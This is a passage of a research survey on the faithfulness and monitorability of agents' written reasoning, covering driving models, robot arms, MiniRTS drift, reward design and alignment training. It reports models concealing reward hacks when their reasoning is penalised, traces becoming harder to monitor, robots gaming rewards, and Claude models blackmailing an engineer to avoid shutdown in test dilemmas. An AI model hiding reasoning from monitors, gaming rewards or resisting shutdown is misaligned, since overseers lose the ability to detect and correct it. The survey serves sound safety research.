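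The table shows how far each edit moved the path, as a percentage of how far blanking out the cameras moved it. The scenes for ORION came from a different collection.

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten to be wrong | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
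| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

AutoVLA's and ORION's outputs changed more when the text was removed than when its meaning was altered. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but giving the model the wrong decision moved the path a fair distance. The model's own text usually implies much the same path as the images, so removing the text makes little difference, but a false text can still pull the car off that path.

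This may explain why some researchers conclude that such text has no effect. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that removing the reasoning barely changed the paths of two driving models, and called the reasoning "functionally decorative". On Alpamayo 1.5, that test alone would have missed the text's influence. But *CausalDriveBench* also gave its models contradictory instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate, and the paths still barely changed as long as the model had the images or a record of its own motion. The text's influence therefore seems to vary widely between models.

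### Models whose words match but do not matter

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well models' stated intentions matched their driving in a simulator and how much those intentions influenced it. ORION had the best match of the three models, with agreement between 74% and 100% at every distance from pedestrians, cars, lights and signs. A reader going by agreement alone would probably have judged it the most faithful.

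The researchers then took a text that had made ORION slow down and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text affected the path, but not through its meaning. ORION's words and driving probably agree because both respond to the same images, as in the example of the two-part network and the tree.

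Alpamayo 1.5's actions matched its text less well, partly because it slowed down early and kept writing that it should slow down. The meaning of the text still clearly affected its driving. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel, and text about accelerating lengthened it. When the researchers kept inserting text about a car that wasn't there, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds.

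Manalu and colleagues found a similar contrast in steering. When AutoVLA's text called for a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, it did so in only 71 of 155, which is close to chance. AutoVLA also receives navigation instructions, which could produce both the text and the turn. The result for Alpamayo 1.5 may understate how well its text matches its steering, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a road that bends right will still end up on the right.

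A model's explanation can also influence its path and still give the wrong cause. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that driving models changed their decisions about as often when researchers hid an irrelevant object as when they hid one that mattered, while people changed theirs only when the hidden object mattered. Manalu and colleagues took an object that a model had named in its reasoning and erased it from the video. The model's new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but its new path didn't always match that reasoning. In one case, the reasoning switched from moving right to moving left, but the path hardly changed.

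### The risks and uses of reasons that work

If text can steer a car, a mistake in the text can cause an accident. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and kept telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, but always stopped without the false text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. ORION's reasoning is useless as an explanation, but false text is also less likely to mislead ORION in a predictable way.

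These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. The Alpamayo models learned from real video, so the simulator's unfamiliar images may have made them rely more on the text.

The same influence also allows correction. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to estimate, word by word, whether Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning would turn out correct. When the estimate was low, the system favoured words more likely to lead to a correct statement. The share of reasoning that a language model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%.

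The test used a simulator built from recordings of real streets. In the 300 hardest of 888 scenes, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The driving model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement must have come through the text. The corrected text also contained more than twice as many statements that the car would brake, and the car lost nearly three times as much speed after them.

Across all 888 scenes, the fall in collisions was too small to be statistically significant. A simpler method, picking the best of four complete explanations, raised correctness to 85.9% but didn't change the collision rate in the hard scenes. More accurate reasoning can therefore improve Alpamayo's driving, but it doesn't do so reliably.

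Reinforcement learning may have given the text this influence. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5, and attribute the difference to extra training meant to make 1.5's words and actions consistent. But they also say that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger underlying model and learned from more data, so the cause is uncertain. If the extra training is the cause, this is the best evidence so far that training can make stated reasons more faithful.

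### A robot arm that ignores its stated intentions

Karnik and colleagues applied the same method to DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. Before each short burst of movement, the model writes what the arm is holding and what it will do next. Correction raised the accuracy of its statements about what the arm was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the model's success rate barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%.

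Researchers also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the model's text. After the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved the right way 9.0% of the time, moved the wrong way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise didn't move noticeably. The 9.0% probably understates the connection, since the arm may need several bursts of movement to reach an object before grasping it. That delay doesn't explain why the gripper moved the wrong way more often than the right way.

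In a further test, they replaced the reasoning in 100 runs of the same tasks:

| Reasoning given to the arm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| True statements | 89% |
| "Grasp" and "release" reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

All these differences could be due to chance. The replacements changed many individual gripper commands, but not in the direction their meaning implied. The arm's reasoning was neither functional nor faithful in these tests, even though the model's developers had used reinforcement learning to strengthen the link between its reasoning and its actions.

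*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found a stronger effect in what Karnik and colleagues identify as the same model. Swapping the names of objects in the reasoning cut the success rate from 97.3% to 76.5%. In the two failures that the researchers inspected closely, the arm reached for the object named in the altered text. Karnik and colleagues also altered object names, but their arm still completed 87% of its tasks. The results conflict, possibly because the studies used different versions of the benchmark and different editing rules. Perhaps only some words in the reasoning affect the arm's actions, which a single score for the whole text would hide.

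### When a reward for faithfulness fails

If overwriting or removing a model's text reveals whether the text is faithful, it seems natural to reward the model for depending on it. Mendi and Bent (2026) tried this in *Why2Speak* with Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The model follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice only about 13% of the time.

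Reasoning affects the model's actions in this task. Without it, the model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the model also missed many more chances to speak, but its overall score was much better.

During reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 point for a correct decision. It earned a bonus of 0.3 if cutting its reasoning short would have changed that decision:

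reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Here "correct" and "dependence" are each 1 or 0. The bonus was meant to encourage reasoning that affects the decision, but it did not measurably increase how much the model's decisions depended on what the reasoning contained, and the decisions were about as good as before.

A control experiment on the original model suggests why. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, but this doesn't show that they depend strongly on the reasoning's content, because replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Both edits disrupt the model's usual format, and it then defaults to speaking. The bonus rewards this default because, whenever silence is correct, a model that speaks if interrupted earns the full 1.3 points, whatever its reasoning contained.

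The content of the first half of the reasoning has a modest but real effect, estimated at 12.6 percentage points by the difference between the two figures. Mendi and Bent also predicted the decision from the model's internal activity. Before the reasoning began, these predictions were hardly better than predictions from the conversation alone. By the end they were almost perfect, with most of the improvement coming in the last quarter. The model therefore seems to reach its decision while reasoning, although this evidence is only correlational.

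The researchers trained three models with the bonus and three with a reward only for correct decisions. The effect of the content was between 6 and 11 points with the bonus, and between −7 and 11 points without it. None of the six exceeded the original model's 12.6 points. Runs with the same reward varied so much that a team with only one run of each could easily have reported a benefit or a harm that wasn't there.

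Pinocchio's reward made the driving model's words and path agree more often, which is what it measured. Mendi and Bent's reward was closer to the causal definition, but a model could get it without using the content of its reasoning. They suggest basing future rewards on tests that control for content, such as comparing a model's own reasoning with filler of the same length. A model that only needs some text before it acts would get no bonus.

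## Observations from large training runs and deployed systems

The companies that build the largest language models train them with reinforcement learning at a far greater scale than the experiments on driving models or group conversations. The language model is itself the policy in these systems, and its reasoning trace is often the only account of a decision that people can read. The trace stays informative only if its words keep their ordinary meaning and the model keeps writing down what matters to the decision. Small experiments show how reward can change what words mean, and developers have published some evidence on what their models leave out.

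### How reward can change what words mean

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies agents made of two networks, an instructor that writes a command in English and an executor that carries it out. When both are trained together on reward, they can start to use words in ways that conflict with their ordinary meaning, which is called semantic drift.

A simple game shows how this happens. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and presses a red or a blue button. The pair earns a point if the executor presses red for a triangle or blue for a square. Let i be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and e the probability that the executor presses the button named. The pair succeeds when both use the words normally or both reverse them:

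expected reward = i × e + (1 − i) × (1 − e)

The reward depends on the shape and the button, but not on the message. Training therefore moves each network towards the other's current behaviour. It raises e if i is above one half and lowers e if i is below, and it adjusts i according to e in the same way. Together, the two adjustments change i + e at a rate proportional to i + e − 1. If the sum starts below 1, it keeps falling until both probabilities reach zero.

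Suppose the executor understands the messages fairly well, with e = 0.7, but the instructor names the right button only 20% of the time. These sum to 0.9, so the executor learns to reverse the words before the instructor learns to use them properly. After training, the instructor writes "push blue" for every triangle and the executor presses red. The pair earns every point, but anyone reading the messages would predict the wrong button every time.

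Jacob and colleagues prove that a second task can prevent this. They add another instructor, which uses the same executor but plays a game with the opposite rule (blue for a triangle, red for a square). Both instructors start with the same habits, so at first they send the same messages. The two games then have opposite effects on how the executor interprets the words, and these effects cancel. While e stays at 0.7, each instructor adapts to the executor. As the instructors' habits diverge, the effects stop cancelling and favour the normal use of the words, so e rises to 1. A reversed code would still earn full reward in both games, but training no longer leads to it.

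The proof covers only networks with one adjustable parameter each, and it assumes that the executor interprets the words more accurately than chance at the start.

### Drift in a strategy game

Jacob and colleagues then tested larger networks in MiniRTS, a game in which players build armies of swordsmen, archers, dragons and other units. The instructor and executor networks first learned to imitate people, using 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The instructor could choose only from the 500 instructions people had used most often, so its messages remained good English even if their meaning changed.

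For the multitask version, the researchers changed the units' strengths, for example by making dragons invulnerable to archers. Each version of the game had its own instructor, and all the instructors shared one executor. To check for drift, they also paired each executor with an instructor that was trained only to imitate people and so still used words as people do. The table gives win rates in the original game, where the networks won 30.3% of the time before reinforcement learning.

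| Executor's training | With its own instructor | With the instructor that imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| One version of the game | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One version, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three versions | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three versions, three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% |

The executors could still interpret much of the imitating instructor's instructions, since they all won far more than 30.3% of their games with it. But longer training raised their win rates much more with their own instructors. For the executor trained on one version, the gap between the two columns grew from 17 to 28 percentage points. Drift may explain part of this gap, but the imitating instructor's strategies are probably also worse.

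Multitask training helped, but less than the table appears to show, because an executor trained on three versions had played three times as many games as one trained on a single version for the standard time. When both had played the same total number of games, the multitask executor won 60.7% with the imitating instructor, and the single-version executor won 59.2%. In three other tests with unfamiliar instructors, the multitask executor's advantage was between two and four percentage points.

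The researchers also compared the unit named in each instruction with the unit the executor built. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed across all unit types, totaled 2.98 after training on one version and 1.98 after training on three. The comparison includes only executors that had been through reinforcement learning, so some of these errors may come from the earlier imitation stage.

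Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen in the original MiniRTS game, so an executor that misreads "swordman" as "spearman" wins more often, and reward reinforces the mistake. The definition of "left of a ladder" in GRAIL also shifted towards whatever earned the rule more reward. A person reading the MiniRTS log would see a sensible order for swordsmen and not know that the executor had built spearmen.

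Large language models train on many different tasks, which by this argument should help their words keep their meaning. The analogy is loose, because a model that reasons before it acts both writes and reads its own text. The argument also doesn't cover what a model leaves out of that text.

### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't lead to a production model.

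During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If all these figures refer to the same hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. Anyone who tracked the problem by counting suspicious words would have thought it was shrinking fast.

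The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but a model can also avoid it by changing what it writes while still taking the shortcuts and earning their reward. In MiniRTS, by contrast, nobody penalised the instructor's words, and they drifted only because the reward did not depend on them.

Google did not run a full experiment, but it had a similar run for comparison, in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good reason to think the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which reinforcement learning might have produced anyway. Two runs are also too few to show how large the effect usually is, and Mendi and Bent's runs with identical rewards differed widely.

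OpenAI also accidentally graded written reasoning during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how much the reasoning revealed. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Both companies' findings may be right, since the effect probably depends on how strongly and how long the grading acts on the text.

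### Reasoning that a model doesn't need to write

A reasoning trace can also become less informative when nobody penalises it. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied the effects of several stages of a model's development. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. The researchers used two indirect measures of it:

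- how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning;
- how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like.

A model that scores high on the first measure has less need to write down its reasons, and one that scores high on the second could keep them out of the text. Neither score shows that a model actually leaves its reasons out, and Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect.

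Researchers found that models solve more problems without written reasoning when the underlying model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all leading companies to publish their own figures.

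This link, if it holds, is a problem for the hope that semantic knowledge makes agents transparent. Language models learn what things mean by learning to predict text well, so the models with the richest semantic priors would also be the ones that least need to write out their reasoning.

The evidence about control is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, and that larger models had somewhat more. Control fell quickly with longer reasoning and with more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also increase control, so the direction of the effect must depend on how developers carry out the training. Cheng adds that Google's Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model, but nobody knew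 this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

Reasoning traces are still useful for monitoring models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found leading models to be "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". Observers who could read a model's reasoning caught more misbehaviour than those who saw only its actions, and longer reasoning typically made misbehaviour easier to detect. The benefit of longer reasoning fits Wang and colleagues' concern, because a model that can do more without writing may write less and so be harder to monitor.

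More recent models show signs of being harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's report that its Astra model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests which indicate that several properties that make such systems monitorable are weakening. It also reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

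OpenAI had little to gain from reporting a weakness in its own product, which makes the result for Astra more credible. But successive models differ in size, architecture, data and training, so comparing them can't identify the cause. Outside researchers can't repeat the training with only one of these factors changed, and they depend on what the companies choose to publish.

### Training a model to write informative reasoning

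Multitask training protects the meaning of words indirectly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) directly trains a model so that its reasoning keeps as much information as possible about its final output. The method restored much of the lost information in models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, for instance by compressing it or by training the models under pressure from a monitor.

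Monitoring also worked on models that had not been degraded. Across three benchmarks, programs that monitored reasoning or internal activity could better predict how the models would behave in situations that matter for safety. This doesn't show that people reading the same reasoning would predict the models better too.

Text can predict an output without influencing it, as ORION's statements about its driving did. The researchers report that consequential reasoning also became more common, which suggests that the training improved more than the agreement between words and behaviour. In Google's run, the model could satisfy the penalty by including less in its text, whereas this training favours reasoning that reveals more, including about outputs that a developer would rather not see.

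### Robots and vehicles that use written language

Some robot makers now use language models to plan tasks and coordinate machines. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026 and presents it as a model for understanding video, orchestrating tasks and helping several robots work together. When a planner writes its instructions in words, people can read what a robot was supposed to do. As in MiniRTS, this record is accurate only if the system that moves the robot acts on the ordinary meaning of those words.

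A practical way to check whether a robot follows the ordinary meaning of its planner's instructions would be to exchange instructors, as Jacob and colleagues did. An engineer could replace the planner with a person, or with a planner trained separately, and see whether the robot still does what the instructions say. Good performance with the original planner isn't enough evidence, because two networks trained together can succeed while using words in a way that only they share.

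Tests for vehicles could start with the experiments that edited a model's reasons in recorded scenes and simulators. The reasons influenced Alpamayo-R1 much less than they influenced Alpamayo 1.5, so a result for one version of a driving model may not hold for the next. A manufacturer that shows such reasons to passengers or accident investigators would have to repeat the tests on the version in the car and after each update.

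## Experiments on whether semantic knowledge brings agents closer to human intentions

A robot that acts on the ordinary meaning of its instructions may still do something nobody wanted, because instructions and rewards leave so much out. Many researchers hope that semantic knowledge will fill the gaps, and they call the resulting agents "human-aligned". The term covers at least three kinds of behaviour. An agent may follow conventions that people share, such as taking "3" to mean ball 3. It may obey an instruction that someone has stated. Or it may avoid harm that its reward doesn't penalise, such as robbing a bystander on the way to a goal. An agent can do some of these without the others. For example, a burglar's robot could be obedient and easy to work with while helping to harm other people.

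### Telling an agent which convention to follow

Hu and Sadigh designed their Q-learning rule, with its λ log p term, for agents that must cooperate with people. They call the method InstructRL and tested it mainly on the card game Hanabi. In the two-player version, each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint about the colour or rank of the partner's cards. Together they try to play five cards of each colour in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

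Hints are scarce, so experienced players give them a second meaning. Under one common convention, a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep this card". The reverse works equally well, so reward gives an agent no reason to prefer either, but a prior can settle the tie. InstructRL has four steps:

1. A person writes an instruction, for example to play any card whose colour the partner has just named, and otherwise to give colour hints.
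2. For each possible last move by the partner and each possible reply, a program asks GPT-3.5 whether the agent should make that reply.
3. The yes-or-no answers become a prior over actions.
4. The agent practises with a copy of itself, starting from an earlier agent that had no special conventions. The prior pulls it towards the instruction, with less force as training goes on.

The trained agents relied mainly on the type of hint named in their instruction. They scored about 23.8 or 23.9 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 23.96 for an ordinary Q-learning agent, so following the instruction barely lowered their scores.

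With the final wording of the instructions, GPT-3.5's answers matched those of a simple rule-based program in every case, so a programmer could have built the same prior without it. Its contribution was a way to specify the prior in plain words. When a simpler instruction led it to answer about 3% of the questions wrongly, the resulting agents still behaved almost identically.

Ten people then each played three games in random order: one with the ordinary agent, one with an agent trained on one of the two instructions, which the player didn't see, and one with an agent trained on the other instruction, which the player read beforehand.

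| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

Because a lost game scores zero, the averages mostly reflect how many games people lost. Excluding lost games, the averages work out to about 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8.

Training an agent to follow an instruction therefore did not make it a better partner for people who hadn't read the instruction. When players had read it, they also rated the instructed agents as more predictable and trustworthy, although the policies were the same. This is a large difference in a small sample.

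The experiment lacks a useful control in which players receive a description of the ordinary agent's habits. This might have helped them too, though the description would have been harder to write because that agent mixes colour and rank hints. The advantage of writing an instruction before training is that training then makes the agent roughly match it. Adding the prior to a finished agent without further training didn't achieve this, and improved that agent's scores with instructed partners by less than 0.2 points.

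Later systems use language models more heavily. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* describes AH2AC2 (2025), in which a language model reads a description of the conventions human Hanabi players use and then picks each move itself. A later revision of *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises LAMARL (2025), in which a language model writes both the reward and a prior policy for teams of robots.

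All of these designs rely on a person to state the convention or on a language model to recognise one that people would expect. Relying on a language model is less certain. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that LLMs and people don't form conventions with each other, so a code that seems natural to a language model's developers may puzzle the model's human partners.

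### Harm that the reward ignores

An instruction can't list everything an agent should avoid. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used 25 text adventures from the 1980s to test whether a language model's moral knowledge could help an agent avoid harms its instructions leave out. Over six months, annotators went through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marked the morally significant events. They rated the severity of each harmful act from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard in a gruesome way, and even in solutions written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by this standard.

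Their baseline agent, CALM, uses the language model GPT-2 to suggest actions and Q-learning to choose among them. To this they added RoBERTa, a language model trained on everyday moral judgements. It reads each suggested action as a short sentence, such as "I steal the lamp", and returns a score f for how immoral the action is. If the score is above a threshold τ, the agent subtracts 10 from the action's estimated value:

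Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 when f(a) > τ

The deduction is large enough to rule out nearly every action that RoBERTa flags. It works like a prior that makes those actions extremely unlikely, and it doesn't change the game's reward.

In the table, harm is the total severity of immoral acts against others in one episode. The fourth row shows results with the annotators' labels in place of RoBERTa.

| Agent | Harm | Share of game completed |
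|---|---|---|
| Random choice among GPT-2's suggestions | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with RoBERTa's judgements | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with the annotators' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

RoBERTa's judgements reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half the total reduction.

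This is direct evidence that semantic knowledge can prevent harm that the reward ignores. It is less clear whether it can do so without hurting performance, because all of these agents averaged less than 4% completion of the games. The expert's score for harm suggests that winning often requires immoral acts, so a more capable agent would face a conflict between winning and avoiding harm that CALM rarely reached. Hendrycks and colleagues did start the agents at five different points in each game, which exposed them to more situations.

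Much of the remaining harm came from RoBERTa's mistakes, since the same ban with accurate labels removed nearly all of it. RoBERTa answered only 63.4% of a difficult set of moral questions correctly. It also received only the action as input, so it could not flag opening a gate as harmful because of what was behind it. A penalty in the reward can take consequences into account, but it worked less well here than the ban. Subtracting half a point from the reward for each flagged action left harm at 2.15.

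Newer language models can play such games and know far more than RoBERTa did, but that knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will behave well once they are trained on a reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reused a set of small grid games in which the agent sees one reward and researchers measure safety with a hidden score. Optimising the visible reward reliably raised it, but did not improve the hidden score and sometimes lowered it.

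### Rewards that language models write

If the trouble lies in the reward, a language model might be able to write a better one. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the best-known method of this kind:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each of them.
3. A measure of success written by people scores the policies.
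4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with a summary of how each of its parts changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The system runs five rounds of search and repeats the whole search five times, generating 400 reward functions for each task. Its rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

"Beat" here means scoring higher on the measure in the third step. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may not capture what people want, and one of their experiments illustrates the problem. They taught a simulated humanoid to run, using a person's written comments in place of the automatic summary. Twenty people then compared videos of this runner and one trained on Eureka's best original reward. Most preferred the runner trained with comments, which was slightly slower but had a safer, steadier gait. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design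 in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls Eureka's reliance on a human-made measure its key limitation.

Agents can also exploit rewards that language models write. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, used grid puzzles such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so it learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. In another puzzle, which involved avoiding lava, rewards written in a single attempt lowered the average success rate from 64% to 38%.

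Wang and colleagues then had the language model revise its rewards after short training runs, using a prompt that included the results and a list of common mistakes. Success on the key-and-door puzzle rose to 97.6%, compared with 58.3% for single attempts and 2.3% with no added reward. But when the prompt for the first attempt also included the list of mistakes and a full description of the interface, revision showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons. Better instructions at the start may therefore account for much of the gain.

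An agent that completes its task in the wrong way is harder to detect than one that fails by walking in circles. In *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. With a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package instead. Because the package reached the target, the success metric counted this as a good result, and Eureka's numerical feedback didn't indicate a problem.

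Their own system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), splits the instruction into parts and uses GPT-5 to check each part against videos of the robot. In one round, the robot leaned on the package and pushed it with its torso. GPT-5 detected little hand contact and changed the reward to multiply the points for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's contact is 0.9 and the right hand's is 0.1, the robot gets only a tenth of those points.

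On this task, a policy trained with an early RDA reward delivered the package every time but scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, the average score was 0.70 for RDA, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for rewards written by people, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower than Eureka's. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, Eureka already scored 0.87, probably because there were fewer ways to succeed without following the instruction.

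The instruction-following scores come from GPT-4.1's ratings of robot videos, not from human ratings. RDA also used GPT-5's ratings of similar videos to help choose its rewards. Two models from the same company may misjudge videos in the same ways, so the scores could overstate how well the robots would satisfy a human observer. The thrown package still clearly violates the instruction, regardless of who rates it.

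Rewards written by language models thus seem to match what people intend fairly well when people care mainly about the outcome. When they also care about how the agent achieves it, the agent's behaviour has to be compared with the instruction.

### Training a language model on reasons

When a language model acts as an agent, developers can put knowledge of intended conduct into the policy itself. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after the company's Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. Each dilemma gives the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

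Claude Sonnet 4 received additional training on different collections of text. The table shows how often it then chose the harmful option. A token is a word or part of one.

| Additional training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines and considers its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
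| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the test. In them, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI discussed what the person should do. The AI took no action, but training on its answers changed how the model acted. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader audit of other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas close to the test did not improve results on such audits.

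In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make it harmless.

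The drop from 15% to 3% is the best evidence that reasons matter, because the AI declines in both sets of examples. But the sets also differ in other ways. To get the reasons, the researchers had Claude write its responses under extra instructions, such as to be open and to respect established rules, then removed those instructions before training, so the responses may have expressed better values as well as more reasoning.

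An ablation of the advice data provides similar evidence. As the last step in producing that data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. A model trained on the answers without this rewriting still made harmful choices 19% of the time. Thoughtful-sounding advice was evidently not enough, so the content of its recommendations or the quality of its arguments must have mattered.

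Not all alignment training carries over this well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

Good conduct may also be tied to Claude's name. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a dilemma had a different name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what the models themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 did too. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a method can work in the situations researchers thought to test and still fail in others, and they don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking.

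### Better conduct without a clearer policy

Most of these agents came closer to what people wanted without becoming easier to understand. The text-adventure agent harmed others less, but neural networks still estimated the value of each action and judged which ones were immoral. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped choosing blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why several of their methods work. After training on advice, the model did write better reasons for its choices. Editing those reasons, as researchers have done with driving models, would show whether the reasons influence its choices.

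Eureka and RDA write rewards as short programs that people can read. Before training starts, a careful reader could spot a reward for every forward step. But readable reward code doesn't make the policy readable, and in RDA's case GPT-5 could detect that the robot was pushing with its torso only by observing its behavior.

Alignment and understanding are more closely tied when an agent has to cooperate with someone. A bystander benefits from an agent that doesn't steal even if they know nothing about how it works, but a Hanabi player needs to know what a partner's blue hint means. The instructed agents followed their conventions whether or not their partners had read them, but only the partners who had read them benefited. Those partners could predict the agents' behavior better, although the agents' networks were as hard to interpret as before.

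An unreadable policy also makes alignment harder to verify. In Pong, researchers inspected named concepts, saw that an agent was following the opponent's paddle, and corrected the agent. Developers of large language models depend mainly on behavioural tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to those in the tests can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.
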